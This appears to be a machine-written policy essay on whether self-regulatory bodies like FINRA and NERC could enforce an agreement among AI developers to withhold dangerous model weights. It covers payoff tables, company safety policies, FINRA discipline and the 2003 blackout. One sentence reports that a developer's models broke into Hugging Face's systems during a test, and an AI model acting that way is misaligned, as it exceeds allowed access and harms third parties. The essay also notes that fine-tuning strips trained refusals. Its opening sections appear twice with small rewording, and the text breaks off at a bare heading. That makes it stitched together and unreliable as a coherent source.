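# Self-regulatory organizations with binding enforcement as models for AI weight-release agreements

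## Weight release, thresholds and self-regulatory organizations

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run and funded largely by an industry, that writes rules for its members and enforces them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US securities brokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) for the companies that run the continent's power grid. Several 2026 proposals would create a comparable body for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Such a body might enforce a release agreement, under which developers would withhold the weights of models above an agreed level of danger.

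### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves, and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

Most people use AI models through a service and never handle the weights. They send a request to computers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. In August 2026, Meta announced that it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, explains that the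 release would let outsiders inspect and alter the model. Before, they could reach it only through Meta's own products or its API, the channel by which other software sends requests to a model.

A developer that offers its model as a service keeps a good deal of control over it, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrates. The model, Astra, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. It set stricter limits for accounts it judged risky and ran monitors that can stop a task midway. It also trained the model to refuse disallowed requests. On tests that try to trick the model into disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had published the weights, the trained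 refusals would have been part of the download, but the tester list, account limits and monitors would not have applied to anyone running a private copy.

But those come off. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune released weights, meaning train them a little further on new data, and so change the model's behaviour at very little cost. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licence terms do not help much either: Meta's licence forbade military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs as a service can patch the model or switch it off. A developer that has published the weights can take down its own download page, and every copy already made goes on working and can be copied again. (Theft has the same effect, so a promise to withhold weights is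 worth only as much as the security around them.)

Weight release also has real benefits. Those listed in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* include letting outsiders test a model for themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. For most models the danger is small and these benefits outweigh it, which is the argument for a threshold rather than a ban.

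### What a release threshold would say

A release threshold is the level of dangerous capability above which developers must withhold a model's weights. For example, members might agree not to publish the weights of any model that gives a novice substantial help in obtaining a biological weapon.

The wording has to define who the novice is, what counts as help, and what baseline that help is measured against. Company policies already contain answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level for models that give anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful assistance in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar level, gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background, and adds that the weapon must have serious potential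 for catastrophic damage.

Both companies wrote these levels as triggers for stronger safeguards, not as rules about weights. A developer running a model as a service can supply those safeguards and go ahead. Most of them are unavailable once weights are published, so a capability level that is tolerable in a service may not be tolerable in a download. OpenAI partly recognises this by counting weight release as a change in deployment that can make an earlier safety assessment out of date. A release agreement would turn that reassessment into a shared rule with a fixed answer. It would also need a separate membership threshold to determine which developers the rules cover.

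### Why a developer acting alone is under pressure to release

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model above the release threshold and must decide whether to publish its weights. The payoffs below are invented. They combine a developer's commercial position with its share of the danger, and higher is better.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
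| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developers A and B both withhold dangerous weights, the weights stay out of circulation and neither developer loses ground. If only one releases, it takes users and influence from the other, which still has to live with the danger. A does better by releasing whether B withholds (4 against 3) or releases (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both release and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by withholding.

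With a penalty *p* for releasing, A gets 4 − *p* from releasing against a rival that withholds, compared with 3 from withholding. Against a rival that releases, A gets 2 − *p* from releasing, compared with 1 from withholding. If *p* is above 1 and certain to be applied, withholding is therefore the better choice for both developers, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other, and neither incurs the penalty because both withhold.

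This result depends on several assumptions. One is that the penalty is certain. If a developer that releases has only a one-in-four chance of being penalized, and weighs the penalty by that chance, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect. Publication is hard to hide, so the doubt would be over whether the model was above the threshold and whether the body would dare to act. Another assumption is that developers cannot escape the penalty by leaving the agreement.

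The example also has no third developer. If an outsider publishes comparable weights, A and B face the danger and lose business even while withholding their own, so mutual withholding is no longer worth 3 to either of them. The penalty may still keep them from releasing, but their sacrifice would achieve very little, and they would have good reason to want to leave the agreement.

A and B also make this choice only once. If they faced it repeatedly, they might not need a penalty, because each could withhold for as long as the other did and release in every later round if the other released. With these payoffs, that strategy works if each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. It is poorly suited to weights, because retaliating means publishing additional dangerous models and does nothing about the one already released.

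The assumption I would press hardest if this were a debate about real companies is the ranking of the payoffs.

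## Weight release, thresholds and self-regulatory organizations

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run and funded largely by an industry, that writes rules for its members and enforces them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for securities brokers in the United States, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does it for the companies that run the continent's power grid. Several 2026 proposals would create a comparable body for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Such a body might enforce a release agreement, in which developers commit to withholding the weights of models above an agreed level of danger.

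### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves, and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

Most people never handle the weights of the models they use. They send a request to computers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Meta announced in August 2026 that it planned to do this with Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the release would let outsiders inspect and alter the model, which they could previously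 reach only through Meta's own products or its API, which other software uses to send requests to the model.

A developer that offers a model as a service keeps a good deal of control over it, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows. Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. It set stricter limits for accounts that it judged risky, and it built monitors that can stop a task midway. It also trained the model to refuse disallowed cyber assistance. On a set of tests that try to trick the model into giving such assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had published the weights, only the trained refusals would have remained in a private copy, because the tester list,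 the account limits and the monitors all depend on OpenAI running the service.

And those come off. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune released weights, meaning train them a little further on new data, and so change the model's behaviour at very little cost. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licence terms do not help much either: Meta's licence prohibited military use, and people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs as a service can patch the model or switch it off. A developer that has published the weights can take down its own download page, but every existing copy goes on working, and its holder can copy it again. (Theft has the same effect, so a promise to withhold weights is worth only as much as the security around them.)

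Weight release also has benefits. Meta points out in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that outsiders can test an open model themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in an essay reported by Nolan that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. When a model poses little danger, these benefits justify releasing it, which is the argument for setting a threshold rather than banning release.

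### What a release threshold would say

A release threshold is the level of dangerous capability above which developers must withhold weights. For example, members might agree not to publish the weights of any model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon.

The wording has to specify who counts as a novice, what counts as help, and what baseline the help is measured against. Existing company policies already contain answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level for models that, compared with the tools available in 2021, meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar level, which gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background and also requires that the weapon could do catastrophic damage.

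Both companies wrote these levels to set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, not as rules about weights. A developer running the model as a service can supply those safeguards and deploy it. Most of them are unavailable once the weights are published, so the same capability may be acceptable in a service but not in a download. OpenAI partly recognises this by counting a weight release as a change in deployment that can make an earlier safety assessment out of date. A release agreement would replace each company's reassessment with a shared rule. It would also need a separate membership threshold to determine which developers the rules cover.

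### Why a developer acting alone is under pressure to release

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model above the release threshold and must decide whether to publish its weights. The payoffs below are invented. They combine a developer's commercial position with its share of the danger, and higher is better.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
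| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release dangerous weights. If both withhold them, the weights stay out of circulation, neither developer loses ground, and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one releases, it gains users and influence and gets 4, while the other loses them, still faces the danger, and gets 1. If both release, each gets 2. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release even though both would be better off withholding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

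With a penalty *p* for releasing, A gets 4 − *p* from releasing against a rival that withholds, compared with 3 from withholding. Against a rival that releases, A gets 2 − *p* from releasing, compared with 1 from withholding. In both cases, withholding is better if *p* is above 1. The same is true for the other developer, so any penalty above 1 that is certain to be applied leads both to withhold. Neither has to trust the other, and neither incurs the penalty.

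The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the penalty is certain. If a developer that releases has only a one-in-four chance of being penalized, and weighs the penalty by that chance, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect as a certain penalty above 1. Publication is hard to hide, so the doubt would be over whether the model was above the threshold and whether the body would dare to act. The result also assumes that neither developer can escape the penalty by leaving the agreement.

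The example also leaves out any third developer. If an outsider published comparable weights, A and B would face the danger and the lost business even while withholding their own, and mutual withholding would no longer be worth 3 to either. The penalty might still keep them from releasing, but their sacrifice would achieve very little, and they would have good reason to want to leave the agreement.

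A and B also choose only once. If they faced the choice repeatedly, they might not need a penalty, because each could withhold as long as the other did and release in every later round if the other released. With these payoffs, that works if each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. It is an unattractive way to enforce an agreement on weights, since the retaliation consists of publishing additional dangerous models and does nothing about the one already released.

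The ranking of the payoffs is perhaps the most doubtful assumption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and generally keep the weights closed, so publishing would mean giving away the product, and a lone release may well be worth less than 4 to them. Meta, by contrast, gained influence over what other developers built through its earlier open models, the Llama family, Nolan notes, even as rivals captured more revenue. A company that would rather have everyone release than everyone withhold is not in a dilemma and has no reason to sign. Meta seems to decide case by case. In September 2026 it still planned to release the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

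### What the companies have written into their own policies

The better evidence of competitive pressure is about safeguards in general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies, and some of the most important policies let a developer do less if a rival does less.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (Critical is the higher level) and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release, and it must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are real constraints, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The clause dates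 from April 2025 and may not last, because OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes comparison with other public models part of the ordinary decision to deploy. When a model reaches one of the framework's misuse levels, Google considers what those models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If they are as capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights where it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

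This reasoning is hard to fault for a single release, because a second set of weights changes little if equally dangerous ones are already public. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual result "risk creep". It also warns that the alternative, a fixed standard, could handicap any developer that keeps to it while others do not.

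Anthropic adopted a fixed standard and later dropped it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without that guarantee on 24 February. The current text, in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

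That reasoning matches the payoff table, but Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the guarantee in anticipation. Competition is also a convenient reason for a company to give when it drops a burdensome promise. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic simply broke its commitments. On either reading, the company did not keep a promise to itself once it faced the prospect of competition.

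Its replacement is partly conditional. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can. It makes a similar promise for when it is clearly in the lead. The evidence is hard to get, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know which case applies. It suggests that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, with independent bodies enforcing standards by voluntary means in the shorter run.

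Developers can still resist the pressure and slow down alone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It held back its largest training run for longer, at what it called great cost, and restarted it on 28 August. But this was a delay of weeks while the company repaired its own safeguards, whereas a release agreement would require developers to withhold weights for as long as the threshold stood.

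### Pledge, contract and statute

The strength of a release agreement depends on what happens to a developer that breaks it. The weakest form is a pledge, a public promise with no penalty beyond loss of reputation. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Meta signed in May 2024, are pledges. So are the company policies above, since Anthropic's board, for example, can approve a new version whenever it likes. In the table's terms, a pledge works only if the loss of reputation alone is worth more than 1.

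A contract among members adds enforceable penalties. Each developer agrees in advance that the organization may investigate, fine or expel it. A member facing a fine larger than its membership is worth would rather leave, unless it has paid a deposit that the organization can keep. The contract also doesn't bind developers that never signed but could release comparable weights.

A statute can prevent companies from avoiding a self-regulatory organization's rules by leaving it. Under a supervised SRO, the law makes compliance with the organization's rules a condition of doing business, and a government agency can review the rules and penalties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises NERC. Mark, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor who wants to adapt this model to AI, concedes that the industry might capture such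 a body but argues that technology companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying. The model also requires a legislature willing to act, and the statute applies only in the country that passed it.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now calls for both parts of this arrangement, "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention. Could an SRO penalize publishing weights above a shared threshold heavily and reliably enough to deter developers, including those that would rather not join?

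## How FINRA compels and disciplines brokers

Federal law requires most US securities brokers to belong to FINRA, so a broker that resigns must usually stop trading. Most of FINRA's power over its members comes from this requirement.

### From a voluntary association to a compulsory one

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to the over-the-counter market, in which dealers trade directly with customers and one another. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), dates from 1939. According to a Cato Institute essay, William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wanted the government to keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoped it would never have to fire. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more control over the rules and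 disciplinary decisions of self-regulatory organizations.

Congress did not generally require brokers to belong to an SRO until 1983, long after that first act, Joseph Hoefer notes in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article in favour of a similar body for AI. The requirement pushed the remaining firms into the NASD, which by then was more than forty years old and already had rules, staff and a disciplinary record.

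The duty to join is now in section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*. A registered broker may not trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association. The main exception is for a broker that trades only on an exchange it belongs to, and exchanges are SROs too. A new firm's registration with the SEC does not take effect until the firm has joined an association or an exchange. According to a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, the association's rules must generally let any registered broker join, so existing members are not supposed to keep rivals out.

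A broker that FINRA expels generally breaks federal law if it keeps trading, whereas a company that loses its membership in an ordinary trade association can stay in business. The threat of expulsion also helps FINRA enforce smaller penalties, because a firm that refuses to pay a fine risks losing its whole business.

Section 19(g) requires an SRO such as FINRA to enforce its own rules and the securities laws against its members unless it has a reasonable justification or excuse for not doing so. If it fails, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend or revoke its registration, and remove the officers responsible. Members therefore cannot lawfully agree to leave an inconvenient rule unenforced.

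### One case, from examination to federal court

Suppose FINRA suspects that a broker traded in a customer's account without permission and that her firm failed to supervise her. FINRA can pursue both. Its suspicion might come from an examination, a customer or its trading surveillance. In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern, and it received about 15,000 investor complaints, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

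If the examiner refers the matter to the Enforcement Department, its staff can demand documents and testimony under FINRA's Rule 8210, and refusing is itself a violation. In one complaint published by FINRA, staff charge a man under that rule, alleging that he twice failed to provide documents and twice failed to appear for testimony.

FINRA has recently begun giving firms more notice and information at this stage. It invited Eckert, a law professor, and Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement programme, and their *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026) lists the changes. Staff now contact a firm before sending a Rule 8210 request, give updates at least every 90 days, and show the firm their evidence before they propose formal action. If they are still considering discipline, they send a warning called a Wells notice, and the recipient generally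 has 30 days to argue against it.

FINRA can end the case here by dropping it or sending a cautionary letter, an informal outcome with no fine. Otherwise its Office of Disciplinary Affairs decides whether to approve a settlement or authorize a formal complaint, as JD Supra's *What Should You Expect, Do, and NOT Do During a FINRA Investigation?* explains.

In a settlement, the firm or broker accepts a penalty and gives up the right to a hearing and an appeal. SG Americas Securities settled in November 2025 over seven inaccurate quarterly reports. It accepted a censure and a $90,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions January 2026* (2026).

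If the broker and her firm contest the complaint instead, a three-person panel hears the case under the procedure described in FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs the panel, and the other two members come from the industry. The panel can censure, fine or suspend either respondent and order repayment to the customer. At most, it can expel the firm and bar the broker from working for any member firm, which excludes her from most of the industry.

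Either respondent can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee within FINRA, and the penalty does not take effect while that appeal is pending. The council's decision is final within FINRA unless the board intervenes. The respondent can then appeal to the SEC, which can uphold the penalty, set it aside, or reduce it if it is excessive. An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend the penalty. However, FINRA changed its rules on expulsion after a federal appeals court objected in 2024 to expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The respondent can appeal the SEC's decision to a federal court.

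The process can take years. FINRA's list of recent decisions includes one from April 2026 whose case number begins with 2018. If that prefix is the year the matter began, as it appears to be, the case took about eight years to get through its first hearing.

### How often FINRA uses its penalties

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.224 billion, about 10% less than in the 2025 budget, and operating revenue of $1.623 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees that depend on each firm's income, trading volume and number of brokers.

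FINRA's fines are small beside these sums. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. That same year its board approved $150 million in fee rebates to members, about twice the amount of the fines. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines and does not tie staff pay to them, which should reduce any temptation to penalize firms for the money.

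The figures below show FINRA's heavier penalties. Those up to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and include cases it resolved on behalf of exchanges. The 2025 figures come from its annual report, which may count slightly differently.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
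| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, and in 2025 it barred about three in every 10,000 of the people it oversees. The numbers could be this low because the threat of these penalties deters misconduct, or because FINRA is reluctant to impose them.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. Total fines rose, but only because of one $26 million fine against two Robinhood companies. Without it, they would have fallen 15%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

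### The NASD and the missing odd eighths

The evidence against the NASD is clearer. In a 1996 report, the SEC found that the NASD had violated section 19(g) by failing to enforce the rules against its most influential members, the market makers on the Nasdaq stock market. A market maker quotes a price at which it will buy a share and a higher price at which it will sell, and earns the difference, called the spread.

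Nasdaq prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but market makers quoted many shares only in even eighths, such as $20¼ and $20½. The narrowest spread on those shares was therefore 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would have lost at least $250 to the spread. Competition might have cut that loss to $125. Market makers who broke the convention sometimes faced harassment, and other market makers refused to trade with them.

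The NASD knew about the convention by June 1990, when a member of its Trading Committee called it an "ethic" and the committee decided that a traders' association should deal with it. Two years later, a senior executive sent management a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads, but the NASD still did not investigate. In 1994, a study by Christie and Schultz raised the possibility of tacit collusion. The NASD publicly denied collusion and sponsored research to discredit the study.

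The SEC blamed much of this on the market makers' influence within the organization. They held a majority on Nasdaq's board and on the most important committees. Industry members also sat on the district committees that had to authorize a disciplinary case before NASD staff could bring one. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought just six cases against a group of firms, including the largest, for failing to honour quoted prices. It brought thirteen in 1995, after learning of the SEC's concern.

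Meanwhile, the NASD put substantial effort into pursuing firms that used an automatic system for small orders, which the market makers disliked. Its New York office also delayed membership applications from firms likely to use the system. The market makers' influence therefore protected them from discipline and also led the NASD to use its powers against firms that interfered with their business.

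Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found that the dealers had made an explicit agreement, but the SEC concluded that the convention harmed investors however it had arisen. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and agreed to end the industry committees' power to block cases. It also committed $100 million over five years, mostly for surveillance and enforcement.

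The law gave the SEC the means to correct a failing SRO, and the SEC used them, but only six years after the Trading Committee's meeting. By then, the NASD had shown little sign of correcting itself.

### Advisers who offend again

The reforms did not keep offenders out of the industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to assemble the records of every US financial adviser from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. Roughly 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. According to the abstract of the published version (2019), about a third of those with records were repeat offenders.

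About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. In total, about 72 of every 100 advisers who committed misconduct either kept their jobs or were back in the industry within a year. The firms that hired the dismissed advisers tended to have worse records themselves. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in misconduct and serve customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's history.

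The study is limited as a test of FINRA because it mostly measures what employers did, has no comparison group of brokers under a different kind of regulator, and uses data that end in 2015. It was also possible only because brokers have to register and FINRA publishes their records. Still, a bar is the penalty that would have stopped the rehiring, and FINRA imposes only about 200 a year.

Other critics think FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG's own analysis identified at least 13 that deserved it.

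FINRA's formal actions against small firms have risen by more than 90% since 2020, while those against large firms have fallen by about 32%, according to calculations by lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*. The lawyers leave open whether FINRA is targeting small firms, and small firms may have broken more rules.

FINRA replies that formal actions are only part of its work, since it also resolves many investigations informally or without action and helps members comply before anything goes wrong. In 2025, it referred 1,729 possible cases of fraud, insider trading and other misconduct to the SEC and other authorities. More broadly, it argues that self-regulation benefits from members' expertise and costs taxpayers nothing because members pay for the whole system.

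Eckert and Paredes largely side with FINRA. They praise the enforcement staff and argue that counts of cases and fines are an imperfect guide to whether a programme works. That is fair, but it also means that FINRA cannot use those counts to prove its success. Their review relied on interviews and their own judgement and did not analyse case data, so it offers little evidence on whether FINRA deters misconduct.

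### What carries over to AI developers

Congress could give an AI SRO nearly the same legal power as FINRA by forbidding companies to sell access to frontier models in the United States unless they belonged to a supervised SRO. Expulsion would then threaten a developer's US revenue. The SRO could demand test results much as FINRA demands documents. It could also bar executives who approved a forbidden release from working for any member, which might worry them more than a fine on their company would.

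But the law would have to explicitly cover weight release itself. Section 15(b)(8) works because a broker cannot do business without trading securities. A developer can publish weights for free, and a company that earns its money elsewhere might not care much about losing the right to sell AI services.

The difference in the number of members is a bigger problem. When FINRA expels a broker, the broker's customers can turn to thousands of others, and FINRA loses little of its fee income. An AI body might begin with only a handful of members, as Hoefer points out in the Washington Examiner. Expelling one could cut off millions of users and deprive the body of a large part of its budget, and every member would know that. The firms left to judge the accused company would also be its direct competitors, and the NASD's treatment of firms that its market makers disliked is a reason to keep them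 off the panel. I expect such a body would find it much easier to fine members than to expel them, but Bennett complains that large firms can afford the fines.

FINRA's procedure also suits small, repeated violations, because the market survives the harm that occurs at each stage of enforcement. A firm that files inaccurate reports for seven quarters can pay a fine and file an accurate report in the eighth. A dishonest broker can repay a customer, and FINRA can suspend or bar her if she offends again.

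A single release of dangerous weights is permanent. FINRA can issue temporary cease-and-desist orders in urgent cases, but a similar order would help only if the enforcement body learned of a release before it happened. Afterward, a hearing panel could at most deter the next developer. The securities industry continues to operate with about 7% of its advisers having misconduct records, whereas a release agreement among a dozen developers could fail because of one member.

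## How NERC's grid standards became mandatory

The power grid is a closer parallel to weight release than the securities business is, because one utility's mistake can black out its neighbours. For almost forty years, North American utilities ran the grid under NERC's voluntary rules, which nobody could enforce. Congress changed that after the blackout of August 2003, and NERC began enforcing binding rules.

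### Rules backed by peer pressure

In November 1965, a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. In response, utilities founded NERC, then called the National Electric Reliability Council, in June 1968. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress passed a law that let the federal government propose its own voluntary standards. According to NERC's chronology of its standards, the government never used this authority.

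The N-1 criterion was central to NERC's rules. It requires an operator to run its part of the grid so that suddenly losing any single line or generator, even the most important one, will not set off a chain of failures. If a line fails, the operator has 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive the next loss as well. That may mean changing which power plants run or, at worst, cutting off some customers. The operator bears the cost of this caution, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

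NERC could not punish an operator that skipped these precautions. It relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up in 2003. Ten regional councils, made up mostly of electricity companies, funded NERC, and members voted on its rules.

The arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, when the law opened transmission lines to competing sellers of electricity. Competition gave companies more reason to spend less on cautious operation, which a monopoly could usually charge to its customers. By the end of the decade, compliance had become inconsistent, according to Illinois Country Living's *Lights Out*.

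The West had two major blackouts in the summer of 1996. On 2 July a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected a second line, and 2 million people lost power. On 10 August three lines in the Northwest sagged into trees. Operators did not realize for about an hour that the grid was no longer secure, and 7.5 million people lost power. An automatic scheme for containing such failures would have cut the August loss from 28,000 megawatts to less than 7,200, but it was out of service. Investigators' recommendations included more careful tree trimming and better training, but NERC had no effective way to track whether anyone followed such advice.

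By then many people in the industry wanted a law, and NERC supported mandatory standards. A task force advising the Energy Secretary had examined the problem by 1998. The Senate passed a reliability bill in 2000, but the House did not. Later versions became part of much larger energy bills, which failed because of disputes over other provisions.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. At 13:31 a generating unit near Cleveland shut down. At 14:14 the software that should have alerted FirstEnergy's control room to trouble stopped working, and the operators did not notice. The task force calculated that just before 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

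FirstEnergy lost a major line at 15:05 and another at 15:32, both because of trees. No dispatcher there realized that the alarms had failed until 15:42. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was supposed to monitor the wider region, gave little help. One of its engineers had switched off a monitoring program's automatic updates to fix an error, then gone to lunch without switching them back on. After colleagues noticed, the program still could not produce a usable picture of the grid for most of the next hour, because it lacked data on a line that had failed elsewhere in Ohio.

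Shortly after 16:00 the failures cascaded across the Northeast and into Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, and cost estimates range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

In the aftermath NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. The task force found that both were true. NERC identified seven violations of its standards, four of them by FirstEnergy:

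- It did not return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- It did not warn neighbouring systems.
- It did not use its analysis tools to assess the state of the grid.
- Its monitoring equipment did not adequately alert its operators.

MISO had failed to notify other coordinators and had relied on outdated data. MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator, also lacked a proper procedure for handling problems near their shared boundary.

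None of the seven violations was about trees, although trees had disabled three of FirstEnergy's largest lines. NERC's standards set no requirements for trimming them. Other standards were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices. NERC and the industry knew that some of the wording was too loose, but they were slow to fix it. Companies that failed an audit had no obligation to correct the problem. MISO also lacked clear authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement that would have provided it.

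The task force put much of the blame on NERC's position, because NERC had "no structural independence from the industry it represents" and no enforcement power. The companies that drafted and voted on the weak standards were at least as responsible for them as NERC was. The task force thought clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". That caution is justified, because the threat of fines would not have fixed alarm software that nobody knew was broken, though it might have persuaded FirstEnergy to trim its trees and test its alarms beforehand.

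The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The task force also recommended funding NERC independently of the companies it oversaw, writing an enforceable standard for clearing trees, and protecting operators from liability when they cut off customers to save the grid.

### Section 215

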